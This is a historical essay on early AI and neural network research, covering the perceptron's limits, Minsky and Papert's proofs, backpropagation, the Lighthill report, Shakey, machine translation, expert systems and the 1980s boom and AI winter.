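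Rosenblatt's technical work was more careful. In the 1958 paper, he concluded that the perceptron probably could not manage human speech, communication and thinking without a change of principle. It could learn to name the colour of an object on the left and the shape of an object on the right. But an instruction such as "Name the object left of the square" was generally too difficult, because it depends on a relation between two objects. He thought following such instructions would take a system "more advanced in principle".

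By 1962 he had an explanation of the problem. To report the sum of a million digits, a basic perceptron would need a way to represent each of the 10^1,000,000 possible sequences. A person keeps a running total instead. The total has fewer than 10^7 possible values and the next digit has ten, so about 10^8 states are enough. Similarly, a perceptron could learn to imitate a digital computer one example at a time, but it would not learn the computer's logic. It would probably fail on any program that its trainers had left out.

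Rosenblatt hoped that networks with more layers or feedback connections would generalise better, and he had some early results to support this. He still did not know how a network could separate an object from its background or recognise abstract relations.

Frank Rosenblatt called the perceptron "first and foremost a brain model" and contrasted his aims with those of artificial intelligence. He considered its most likely applications to be reading machines, recognition of clearly separated spoken words, and very limited recognition of pictures. He thought researchers needed much more fundamental knowledge before they could design a perceptron to compete with a person under normal conditions. These expectations were sensible, and by the late 1990s a system that used neural networks from Bell Laboratories was reading several million bank cheques a day.

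Rosenblatt's larger ambition was for perceptrons to give computers "eyes and ears". The symbols in Newell and Simon's programs were only code numbers to the computer, but Rosenblatt believed a machine that shared people's sensory experience could understand what words referred to. He thought giving computers senses was probably a necessary first step towards a truly useful problem-solving computer, and he expected his approach to merge with Newell and Simon's as perceptrons became more advanced. Sensory experience turned out to be less necessary than he supposed. The first version of ChatGPT, in 2022, could solve many kinds of problem without access to images or sound.

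### Why a single layer cannot compute exclusive-or

The simplest rule that a single layer cannot compute is exclusive-or, which takes two inputs. Its output is on when exactly one input is on, and off otherwise.

Suppose both inputs connect directly to a single response unit, with weights w₁ and w₂. The unit switches on when its total exceeds a threshold, θ. The weights have to meet four conditions:

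| First input | Second input | Desired output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Off | 0 ≤ θ |
| On | Off | On | w₁ > θ |
| Off | On | On | w₂ > θ |
| On | On | Off | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

The second and third conditions together require w₁ + w₂ to be greater than 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ must be greater than θ. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no choice of weights and threshold will work, however long the training lasts.

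A complete perceptron can avoid the problem if one of its association units responds only when both inputs are on, because a strong negative weight from that unit will then turn the response off. But training doesn't change the connections to the association units, so this unit has to be there already, by chance or by design. That is easy to arrange for two inputs, but a picture of 400 points has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible patterns, too many for anyone to supply a unit for every combination that might matter.

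Researchers knew well before 1969 that a neural network with a single layer couldn't compute some rules. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or as an example. He pointed out that extra layers could compute any such rule, but nobody had found a general way to train them.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

Marvin Minsky and Rosenblatt had been classmates at the Bronx High School of Science, and they argued about perceptrons at conferences in the late 1950s and early 1960s. After Seymour Papert came to MIT in 1963, he and Minsky set out to prove what perceptrons could not do. They published the results in *Perceptrons* in 1969.

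Minsky and Papert mostly studied machines with one layer of adjustable weights, in which each association unit receives input from only a small part of the picture. Without a limit of this kind, a single unit could use the whole picture as input and compute the answer by itself, which would defeat the purpose of combining many simple units.

Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can tell whether the number of black points is odd or even only if at least one association unit sees every point. Exclusive-or is the same problem with two points. They also showed that no fixed limit on the number of points each unit sees is enough to decide whether a figure is connected (all in one piece), because the number that some unit has to see grows with the size of the picture.

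The argument for units that each see only a small region uses three long horizontal bars, one above another. Short vertical strokes at the left and right ends each join the middle bar to either the top or the bottom bar. The figure is in one piece if the strokes join different pairs of bars, but if they join the same pair, one bar is left unconnected.

No unit can see both ends. Let a be the total contribution of the units that see the left end when its stroke is in the upper position, and a′ their contribution when it is in the lower position. Let b and b′ be the same for the right end, and c the contribution of all the other units, which see no change. If the machine is to answer "connected" only when its total is above zero, it needs:

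- both strokes upper: a + b + c ≤ 0
- both strokes lower: a′ + b′ + c ≤ 0
- left upper, right lower: a + b′ + c > 0
- left lower, right upper: a′ + b + c > 0

Adding the first two conditions gives a + a′ + b + b′ + 2c ≤ 0. Adding the last two gives a + a′ + b + b′ + 2c > 0. These cannot both be true, so the machine must get at least one of the four figures wrong. This is the same contradiction as in the exclusive-or case, but for a larger picture.

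Minsky and Papert proved nothing comparable about training networks with several adjustable layers. They offered only their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and said that confirming or rejecting this judgement was an important research problem. They allowed that someone might discover a powerful learning theorem for such networks.

David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people are bad at these tasks too. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots. Rosenblatt wanted to model human perception, so a machine with the same weakness did not embarrass him. Block also complained that Minsky and Papert had treated the simplest perceptron as the finished design, although its supporters considered it a "temporary handhold" on the way to networks with more layers and feedback.

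Block's second point was the stronger one. A model of perception does not need to count dots, but a general intelligence should be able to count them when asked. The 1969 proofs were correct about the machines they covered, but whether the whole approach had failed depended on other machines, and Minsky and Papert had only an intuition about those.

### Did the book end the funding?

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in a standard textbook, which Muehlhauser quotes, that funding for neural networks "soon dwindled to almost nothing" because of *Perceptrons*. The dates do not fit this account very well, because two of the three main American groups had already left the field when *Perceptrons* was published.

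Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had tried repeatedly to train networks with several adjustable layers. Widrow later recalled that they never succeeded and that this was a main reason he stopped working on neural networks. In the mid-1960s he began applying his learning rule to antennas and other signal-processing equipment, with more success. The group at the Stanford Research Institute turned to the robot Shakey.

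Funding was also already going to other approaches. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, provided about three-quarters of American AI funding in the ten years from 1964, and concentrated it in a few centres that favoured symbolic methods. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman left neural networks out of their 1963 anthology because they considered progress in the area "barely discernible".

Minsky and Papert may still be partly to blame, because their arguments were circulating long before the book. Minsky published a criticism of perceptrons in 1961. Charles Rosen, who worked on networks at the Stanford Research Institute, remembered that Minsky had "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business".

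In *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) disputes the story that *Perceptrons* had shown progress in neural networks to be impossible. He argues that the evidence left researchers room to disagree, and that this reading became accepted because symbolic AI was establishing itself as the legitimate approach, with its own funding and authority.

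In the expanded 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert said that progress had already nearly stopped by the time the book first appeared, because researchers lacked adequate theories. In his essay *One AI or Many?*, published the same year, Papert mocked the usual history as a fairy tale about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial. But he admitted that some hostility lay behind the book, which he and Minsky wrote partly because they believed that misguided network projects were wasting money and effort.

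Both sides therefore accept that neural networks were in trouble before 1969, but they disagree about whether it was reasonable to abandon them. The book probably did more to discourage people from returning to the field in the 1970s than to start the decline. Rosenblatt, the most prominent person who might have answered it, died in a boating accident in 1971.

### Backpropagation

A second layer makes exclusive-or easy to compute. Two units sit between the inputs and the output, and each receives both inputs with weights of 1. They are called hidden units because they are neither inputs nor outputs. The first has a threshold of 0.5, so it comes on if at least one input is on. The second has a threshold of 1.5, so it comes on only if both are. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5 and receives the first hidden unit's signal with a weight of 1 and the second's with a weight of −1.

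| Inputs | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Total at the output | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Getting a network to learn such weights is harder, because when the output is wrong, the trainer knows the correct value for the output unit but not for each hidden unit.

Rosenblatt had worked on this problem in 1962 with what he called a "back-propagating error correction procedure". After a mistake, the procedure picked association units at random from those that were contributing to the error or could help correct it, and adjusted their incoming weights. He proved that, with limits on the size of some weights, it would eventually find a solution if one existed. But he still listed finding an efficient method as an unsolved problem. His units were either on or off, so a small change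 to a weight usually had no effect, and he had no way to calculate which changes would help.

David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams used units whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as their total input increases. A small change in any weight then makes a small change in the network's output, and calculus gives its size. Paul Werbos had described the method in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but it became widely known only after their publications of 1986. For the exclusive-or network, it works as follows:

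1. Present one of the four input pairs and calculate the activity of every unit.
2. Calculate the output unit's error signal: (desired output − actual output) × actual output × (1 − actual output).
3. Calculate each hidden unit's error signal: the output's error signal × the weight from that hidden unit to the output × the hidden unit's activity × (1 − its activity).
4. Change each weight by r × the error signal of the unit that receives the connection × the activity of the unit that sends it. Adjust the thresholds in a similar way.
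5. Repeat with the other input pairs until the errors are small.

Suppose only the first input is on, so the output should be 1, but it is 0.5. The hidden units have activities of 0.6 and 0.5, and their weights to the output are 1 and −1. The output's error signal is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. The first hidden unit's error signal is 0.125 × 1 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.03, and the second's is 0.125 × (−1) × 0.5 × 0.5, or about −0.03.

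The first input's weight to the first hidden unit therefore goes up a little, and its weight to the second hidden unit goes down. When both inputs are on and the output should be 0, the weights change in the opposite directions. After many repetitions, one hidden unit can come to detect whether at least one input is on, and the other whether both are, although no one programmed them to do so.

Backpropagation has no guarantee like the perceptron's. The network can get stuck where every small change to its weights increases the error. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams found that this rarely mattered in practice, and wrote that Minsky and Papert's pessimism about learning in multilayer machines "was misplaced".

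Minsky and Papert objected in 1988 that the experiments had used small problems, and that success on these did not show how the method would perform on large ones. The objection was reasonable at the time, and nobody could answer it without much larger networks.

### What the revival promised

The main statement of the revival was *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), two volumes by Rumelhart, the psychologist James McClelland and their colleagues. They opened by asking what makes people smarter than machines. They answered that the brain's architecture is better suited to tasks such as seeing objects, understanding language and remembering what is relevant. This implies that computers organised more like brains could do such tasks better. But the books were mainly about human psychology, and most of the networks in them modelled particular abilities.

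One of the best-known models learned the past tense of English verbs. It had 460 input units, each connected to all 460 output units. After training on 420 verbs, it could produce the past tense of many verbs it had not seen. It also made some of the mistakes that children make, such as adding a regular ending to an irregular verb. Rumelhart and McClelland presented it as evidence that people might follow a rule of grammar without having the rule explicitly stored in their heads, not as a step towards a machine that could hold a conversation.

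In another chapter they considered why people are smarter than rats if both have brains made of similar networks. They pointed out that people have much more cortex, particularly in areas not devoted to the senses or movement, and that people grow up among other people and the tools of a culture. This comes close to saying that a bigger network with richer experience will be more intelligent. But they were explaining a difference between animals, and their explanation relied on where the extra cortex was as well as how much there was.

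Engineers had more practical aims. In 1986 Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built NETtalk, a network of 309 units that learned to pronounce written English. The Pentagon's research agency, by then called DARPA, commissioned the *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1988), with Widrow as its director. The study was meant to identify possible military applications, assess the existing technology, work out what further technology the applications needed, and plan a five-year research programme. None of these tasks required a forecast of general intelligence. The study did compare the nervous systems of animals, including the leech, the fly and the bee, with the computers then used to simulate neural networks, which gives some idea of the scale its contributors had in mind.

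The revival therefore provides little evidence that connectionists of the 1980s predicted human-level machines would arrive soon. People who estimated computing power, such as Hans Moravec and David Waltz, came closest to making such a forecast.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn published the most influential attack on the revival in 1988. They argued that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A symbolic theory explains this easily, because both thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement. But nothing about networks in general prevents a designer from building one with a unit for the first thought and none for the second.

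Fodor and Pylyshyn anticipated that connectionists might answer by designing networks whose parts recombine. They argued that such a network would just be a way of running a symbolic system, as electronic circuits are a way of running a program. It might interest engineers or biologists, but it would not be a new theory of the mind. Their argument was about how to explain human thought, so even if correct, it would not rule out a network that behaved intelligently.

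Paul Smolensky, one of the contributors to *Parallel Distributed Processing*, proposed a code that keeps track of who does what without using separate symbols. A simple version uses four units, one for each combination of a person and a role:

| Thought | John as lover | John as loved | Mary as lover | Mary as loved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mary loves John | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

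A network that recorded only which people were involved would represent the two thoughts identically. Smolensky's method gives them different patterns, even when each person and role is itself a pattern spread over many units. He argued that in that case the symbolic description was only an approximation, and the exact laws were those of the network. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that a network could use such a code but did not have to, and that the code therefore did not explain why human thought is always systematic.

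Later experiments partly support both sides. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to carry out commands such as "walk twice". When the training included "jump" only as a single word, the networks got only about 1% of longer commands containing it right, as Fodor and Pylyshyn would have expected. But in 2023 Lake and Baroni trained a standard type of network on a long series of small artificial languages, and it learned to combine new words about as systematically as people did in the same test, without a programmer building in symbolic rules.

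### Did anyone expect size to make networks general?

Early connectionists knew that larger networks performed better. In 1958 Rosenblatt calculated that, with enough association units, a perceptron could sort pictures into classes with as few errors as its designer wanted, provided the task was suitable. When he turned to harder abilities in 1962, however, he listed the need for an "excessively large system" among the perceptron's defects and looked for better designs to reduce the size required.

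Rosenblatt also had no cheap way to build large networks. He called the Mark I's motors and hand-wired connections "intolerable solutions for very large systems", and hoped that microelectronics would eventually provide something better. A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, makes a similar point about later hardware. Conventional computers saved silicon by reusing one small piece for every step, the commenter argues, while special circuits for a large parallel network would have needed more than anyone could afford.

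The table compares a few networks from each period. In recent language models, the adjustable numbers are called parameters, and most of them are connection weights. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Network | Adjustable weights or parameters | Training material |
|---|---|---|
| Mark I perceptron, about 1960 | 512 | Letters and simple shapes |
| NETtalk, 1986 | 18,629 | About 1,000 words in one experiment |
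| Past-tense model, 1986 | 211,600 | 420 verbs |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI), 2020 | 175 billion | About 300 billion tokens |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI), 2025 | 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion tokens |

The past-tense model had about 400 times as many adjustable weights as the Mark I. Kimi K2 has nearly 5 million times as many parameters as the past-tense model, though it uses only about 32 billion of them for each token. Researchers could hardly have learned from an experiment with a few hundred verbs how a network the size of Kimi K2 would behave.

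In a 1989 survey of connectionist learning methods, Hinton wrote that the existing procedures worked well for small tasks, and that the new challenge was to make them learn faster and generalise better so they could handle larger, more realistic ones. He hoped for larger networks, but he expected to need better learning methods first.

In a 2024 interview, Hinton said that his former student Ilya Sutskever, later a co-founder of OpenAI, used to insist that networks would work better if researchers just made them bigger. Hinton had thought this was a bit of a cop-out and that new ideas would be needed too. By 2024 he thought Sutskever had been basically right, although new ideas had also helped. He recalled that in the early days he and his colleagues had imagined computers perhaps a hundred times faster, and had no idea they would become something like a billion times faster. In December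 2024 he told BBC radio that AI had advanced further than he had expected by then, though he had thought it would get there at some point.

Sejnowski gave a similar account in a 2020 article, writing that nobody in the 1980s knew how well the learning methods would work as networks grew. Both men were looking back after their field had succeeded, and memory of past expectations is unreliable. But neither claimed to have foreseen the result, and Hinton's 1989 survey supports his account.

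Networks have changed in design and training data as well as size. GPT-3 and Kimi K2 use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and they learned from more digital text than existed in 1986. Researchers still disagree about how much more capable larger networks can become. The connectionists of the 1980s had a training method that is still in use, but they could not test it on a network with a trillion parameters, and they had no strong reason to expect it to produce a system that could converse on almost any subject.

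## Did the laboratories work on general intelligence or on narrower goals?

The laboratories worked mostly on narrower goals. Researchers who hoped for a generally intelligent machine spent their grants on a robot that pushed boxes, programs that translated Russian, and programs that checked orders for computers. Some of their proposals were similarly modest, but others promised far more than anyone could build, and the press often added further promises.

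### Shakey

The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) worked on its mobile robot, Shakey, from 1966 to 1972. In the Life magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) wrote that the robot could explore the Moon for months by itself and, with very little change, could work in warehouses and libraries or on assembly lines.

In December 1965, SRI proposed that the US Air Force pay for research on "intelligent automata" for reconnaissance. According to the extracts in *1967 – "Shakey"*, a page on the history of the robot Shakey, the long-range goal was to have, between 1970 and 1980, a machine that could gather and transmit information in a hostile environment. Such machines might perceive their surroundings in rich detail, build internal models, devise experiments to test the models, and learn from a teacher or from experience. These are most of the abilities that Donald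 Michie later listed for an intelligent system. For the first stage, however, SRI offered only a computer controlling a simple vehicle with sensors for sight, touch and sound.

Shakey was working by late 1969. In a test that October, the team told it to push a box off a platform that it could not climb unaided. The robot found a ramp, pushed it against the platform, rolled up and pushed the box onto the floor. Darrach described almost exactly this scene, so he was embellishing a real result, even if nobody demonstrated it for him.

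The researchers described the robot more plainly to specialists. Charles Rosen of SRI called his paper for an American Nuclear Society conference, held the same month as the Life article, *An Experimental Mobile Automaton* (1970). In *Research and Applications*, Raphael, Duda and colleagues told NASA, which was also funding the work, that the robot could plan, learn and carry out tasks by itself, but specified that it did so in a laboratory. Nilsson's *Shakey the Robot* (1984) credited it with a "limited ability" to perceive and model its environment.

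SRI retired Shakey after a last public demonstration in the summer of 1973, without having built a reconnaissance machine. The project did produce useful techniques, including A*, a method of finding routes that adds the distance already travelled to an estimate of the distance left and explores the route with the lowest total first. Programmers still use it in video games and route planners. Darrach largely invented the Moon explorer, but the Air Force proposal came from SRI itself, and by 1980 no robot had the abilities it described.

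### Machine translation

In machine translation, the researchers themselves made the boldest public claim. On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program in New York that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English. The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules, and its makers had chosen sentences that suited it. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, predicted in IBM's press release that machine translation in important fields might be achieved in three to five years.

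The agencies that funded machine translation wanted to read Soviet science, and they judged the results by quality, speed and price. Georgetown delivered a working system, and by 1964 scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee were using its rough translations from Russian. Readers who knew the subject could often follow them.

That same year the agencies set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to review the field. Its chairman was John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who had doubted the case for intelligent machines at the 1961 panel. In 1966 the committee concluded that no machine had yet translated general scientific writing and that none would do so soon, according to a passage Muehlhauser quotes from Russell and Norvig's textbook. It also found no shortage of human translators, who were faster, more accurate and cheaper than machines.

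Most American translation groups then lost their funding, and the field took more than a decade to recover. Russell and Norvig write that the US government cancelled all its funding for translation projects, but this slightly overstates the cuts, because the Air Force began using another Russian translation program, Systran, in 1970.

Funders paid for translation as a narrow product, but Bar-Hillel's example of the box in the pen suggests that translating well requires knowledge of almost everything people write about. A laboratory could therefore promise something limited in good faith and later discover that it needed a much more general machine to deliver it.

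### British robotics and the Lighthill report

At the University of Edinburgh, Michie's group built a series of robots called Freddy. Pat Ambler recalls in *Robot memories* (2009) that the group wanted to write programs that dealt with the real world, and decided that building a robot with cameras would be easier than simulating that world. Freddy II worked at a table that moved beneath its arm and cameras, which hung from a fixed frame, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh Freddy Robot (Mid 1960s to 1981)*. The robot could pick out wooden parts from a random pile and assemble them into a model.

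The robot's name suggested wider abilities. Michie said in 2002 that it came from the initials of a longer title for a friendly robot that would teach, converse, entertain, look up information and organise knowledge. National Museums Scotland has found no official record of why the group chose the name.

In the early 1970s Edinburgh wanted an expensive American computer, the DEC System 10, to run programs from the big American laboratories. The Science Research Council, which funded most university science in Britain, was worried about costs. Its chairman asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an independent view of the field. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and finished his survey in July 1972. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains the survey and four replies.

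Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories:

- A, advanced automation, such as reading printed characters or assembling products;
- C, computer-based studies of the central nervous system, including psychology;
- B, building robots, by which he meant any device or program that imitates a human ability without doing a useful job, and which was supposed to be a bridge between the other two.

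He thought that A and C had clear aims and some respectable results. The case for AI as a single field therefore depended on B, and he argued that B had failed. General problem-solving methods all ran into the combinatorial explosion. Programs such as DENDRAL, in chemistry, escaped it because people had supplied a great deal of detailed knowledge about one subject. In chess, the programmers' skill went into the formula for judging positions, while the computer contributed "speed, reliability and biddability". He found these successes encouraging for specialised programs, but not evidence of progress towards a general-purpose program, "the coveted long-term goal of AI activity", which he concluded seemed as remote as ever.

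The best counterexample was Winograd's program at MIT, which could discuss a table of toy blocks in English. Lighthill praised it at length. But a large computer had only just managed a slow conversation about a few blocks, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to make the same methods fail on a much wider subject.

"Able and respected scientists", whom Lighthill did not name, had written to him privately that an all-purpose intelligence with knowledge on a human scale was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill reported the opposite view, which proved right, that it was unrealistic to expect highly general systems that could learn and handle a large store of knowledge in the twentieth century. He was less accurate about a narrower task, machine recognition of handwriting, which he thought was "completely out of reach". Within 25 years,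 neural networks were reading handwritten amounts on bank cheques.

### The replies to Lighthill

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, proposed that B should stand for basic research. Its aim, he wrote, was to find the mechanisms that can produce intelligent behaviour and the principles behind them. Michie compared the robots to wind tunnels. He argued that the bridge between aircraft design and the study of bird flight is aerodynamics, not the building of wind tunnels. He admitted that the equivalent theory of intelligence was still primitive.

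Michie also complained about Lighthill's methods. Lighthill listed Minsky, McCarthy and other leading Americans among the influences on his survey, but he had only read their work and had not asked for their opinions. Michie implied, too, that Lighthill had visited Edinburgh without asking to see the robots. Lighthill's categories were hard to apply there, because he named factory assembly as one of the most promising parts of A, and Edinburgh's Freddy II learned to do assembly.

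McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* made the same objection as Sutherland in more detail. He thought the three categories left out the main scientific work of AI, which was to study information and problem solving independently of both applications and brains. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors.

Lighthill had pointed out that an automatic landing system for aircraft outperformed human pilots without using AI. McCarthy answered that the system had radio signals to guide it and a straight, cleared runway. Landing on an unprepared dirt strip that might have cows or potholes would require AI. The example supports both McCarthy's claim that there was a separate problem to study and Lighthill's claim that nobody was close to solving it. McCarthy wrote that AI techniques were not nearly ready for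 the similar problem of driving a car in an uncontrolled environment.

McCarthy mentioned that he would lose a £250 bet if chess programs did not rise above the level of an experienced amateur by 1978. He lost it that year, when David Levy, a Scottish international master, beat the best program in a match.

In an earlier draft, McCarthy (1973) suspected that the categories had a tactical purpose. If AI has scientific problems of its own, a council may fund them generously or meanly but should not abandon them. If AI is only a means to other ends, a council can drop it as soon as something better comes along. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) gives this suspicion some support, reporting the historian Jon Agar's finding that Lighthill received quite a strong steer about what his survey was expected to find. But Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) argues that Lighthill believed throughout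 his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems, so he may have needed little steering.

British AI lost the confidence of the academic establishment for almost a decade. According to one history that Muehlhauser quotes, the survey led the government to end support at all but two universities. Edinburgh reorganised in 1974 and gave Michie a separate unit outside the new Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to the university's *A Short History of the Antecedents of the School of Informatics*. Research continued, and the Edinburgh group developed Freddy II between 1973 and 1976. Large-scale funding returned after 1982 through the Alvey programme, a national computing programme. Its AI funding was for "intelligent knowledge-based systems", which were much closer to Lighthill's category A than to a general-purpose robot.

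### Criticism from inside the field

McCarthy thought Lighthill's criticism of AI had failed, but he too saw problems in the field. He wrote that much of AI had the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which researchers got a computer to do something new and published the fact without explaining how the program worked or what it revealed about intelligence. He also criticised colleagues who announced general schemes that could supposedly handle any problem once someone supplied the facts. He named the General Problem Solver (GPS) as one of two schemes whose inventors had such faith in them that they published predictions with dates.

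Drew McDermott, a younger American researcher, criticized programmers for naming programs after the abilities they hoped to give them. He called these names "wishful mnemonics", and using them was one of the bad habits he attacked in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). The paper described AI as a field that had always been on the border of respectability, and therefore of "crackpottery".

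In a passage quoted in *Wishful mnemonics* (2023), McDermott imagined a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. By choosing that name, the researcher assumes what he has yet to show, and may mislead "a lot of people, most prominently himself". McDermott recommended that the researcher instead call the loop G0034, which would not change how the program runs, and then see whether he could convince anyone that G0034 implemented some part of understanding.

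McDermott applied the same test to GPS. He thought the name "General Problem Solver" had caused a lot of needless excitement, and that "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher" would have been more accurate.

He also mocked researchers who found faults in the first version of a program and treated this as equivalent to having written the second. Ireson-Paine notes in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* that McDermott admitted to making these mistakes himself. The article is a polemic rather than a survey, so it cannot show how common these habits were, but it suggests that researchers could mislead themselves without help from reporters.

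### From general problem solvers to expert systems

During the 1970s researchers increasingly gave up on general problem solvers. Nils Nilsson, a leader of the Shakey project, later explained that building general intelligent systems had proved "very hard". Danny Hillis, who first visited the MIT laboratory as a freshman in 1974, found AI growing explosively and wondered whether general intelligence could be far off. When he joined as a graduate student a few years later, he recalled, the simple demonstrations had "turned out to be just that", and the methods did not seem to work on larger problems.

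Expert systems avoided the difficulty by staying within one subject. The first major commercial success was R1, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (not Drew McDermott) began in 1978 for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital sold its machines as collections of parts, and an order might leave out a cable or include more devices than the power supply could run. R1 checked each order, added what was missing, and drew diagrams showing technicians where everything went.

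Its knowledge consisted of rules with conditions and actions. One rule, slightly simplified, was:

- if the current task is to assign a power supply, a module is already in the cabinet, there is space for its power supply, and one is available,
- then put the power supply in that space.

GPS had few facts about any subject and searched for a sequence of steps. R1 had hundreds of rules so specific that at almost every point one of them identified the right next step. It therefore needed very little search, and the combinatorial explosion hardly arose.

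By 1986 R1 was saving Digital an estimated $40 million a year, according to Russell and Norvig. Two years later the company was using 40 expert systems. The chemical company DuPont was using 100, which together saved it about $10 million a year, an average of $100,000 each. R1 was thus an exceptional success even among expert systems.

It also took a lot of work to maintain. By 1987 it had about 6,200 rules, and Digital's staff had to change roughly half of them every year as the company altered its products, even though a catalogue listed every part. Nobody could have maintained a similar set of rules for everyday life this way.

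An expert system had no knowledge outside its subject. In 1984 McCarthy discussed the example of MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended antibiotics for infections. For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would prescribe two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient might die first, because the program had no information about cholera patients' urgent need for fluids.

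### Was the boom of the 1980s about general intelligence?

Muehlhauser thinks the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about useful, narrow products rather than human-level machines. His evidence includes two articles in Fortune magazine. The first, from 1982, opened with the question of whether AI was on the threshold of a breakthrough, but was mostly about how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. In the second, two years later, Marvin Minsky and the language researcher Roger Schank said that expert systems relied largely on 20-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical.

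Sales figures also support his claim. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, and customers were buying expert systems, vision systems, industrial robots and the computers to run them. But three of the decade's largest or most ambitious research programmes had broader aims, which makes them a harder test of his claim.

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme, in 1981. In their preliminary report, Tohru Moto-oka and his colleagues said the new computers would come closer to human intelligence, and proposed to build them around logical inference instead of arithmetic. They expected the machines to raise productivity and help Japan cope with an ageing population. The project's targets were specific. One was a translation system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words that would be 90% accurate,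 and people would handle the remaining 10%.

DARPA published its plan for the Strategic Computing Initiative in October 1983, partly in response to Japan. The agency predicted computers with humanlike abilities to plan and reason, and asked for about $600 million over five years. It planned to demonstrate them in a driverless vehicle for the Army, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. The vehicle's possible missions included reconnaissance, which SRI had proposed to automate by 1980.

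Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a consortium that American companies had formed to compete with Japan. He wanted to write down the everyday knowledge that expert systems such as MYCIN lacked. In 1986 Lenat and two colleagues described Cyc as a way to overcome the "brittleness" of existing programs. Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum later argued that a machine facing an unexpected situation has to fall back on increasingly general knowledge. They planned to enter enough knowledge by hand that the program could learn the rest by reading.

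| Programme | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second | Prototypes passed 100 million by 1992 |
| Fifth Generation | Translation with 100,000 words and 90% accuracy | Missed |
| Strategic Computing | A vehicle that finds its own way across tens of kilometres of open country | In 1987, about 600 metres at 3 km/h; up to 20 km/h on a clear road |
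| Cyc | Enough common sense in about ten years, for some 350 person-years of work | 24.5 million statements by 2017, after more than 1,000 person-years, but people still had to enter much of the knowledge |

The Japanese project cost more than $400 million and ended without a commercial success. Strategic Computing cost about $1 billion over ten years. DARPA's work on planning led to DART, a program that scheduled military transport during the Gulf crisis of 1990 and 1991. The agency said DART alone had repaid its 30 years of investment in AI, but this is a large claim, and the agency was assessing its own spending.

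Muehlhauser is right about most of the boom. Companies bought narrow products, and neither the Japanese nor the American government programme named a year for a machine that could do everything a human mind can. But both programmes' documents used the language of human intelligence to introduce lists of separate applications, so someone who read only the opening pages could easily have expected a more general machine.

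Cyc is the exception, because Lenat was trying to build a foundation for general intelligence. He gave a schedule only for the first stage, which was a store of knowledge and not a human-level machine. One project at one consortium does not overturn Muehlhauser's account, but it shows that some work toward general intelligence continued after the turn to expert systems.

### The 1984 panel and the AI winter

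Some of the strongest warnings about the boom came from people who had lived through the previous one. In August 1984, a panel at the American Association for Artificial Intelligence's conference in Austin, Texas, discussed whether AI was heading for a dark age. The speakers included Schank and John McDermott, the creator of R1. The moderator, Drew McDermott, described "deep unease" among researchers who had been in the field for more than about four years. They feared that expectations were too high and would end in disaster.

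McDermott described a worst case for the next five years. Strategic Computing would collapse when its vehicles failed to move, the Fifth Generation would make no progress, every new AI company would fail, and researchers would rename their projects because nobody would fund anything called AI. Some people were already calling this an "AI winter", by analogy with the winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. McDermott did not think the worst case likely, but he urged the field to prevent it by disciplining itself and educating the public.

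Much of the worst case happened anyway. In 1987 the market collapsed for Lisp machines, costly computers designed to run programs in McCarthy's language, because ordinary workstations could now run those programs for less. The same year Jacob Schwartz, the new head of computing research at DARPA, began to cut spending on AI. Many expert-system companies closed or moved into other kinds of software, and the Fifth Generation project wound down in 1992. The worst case was too bleak in one respect, because Digital and other large firms kept using programs that saved them money.

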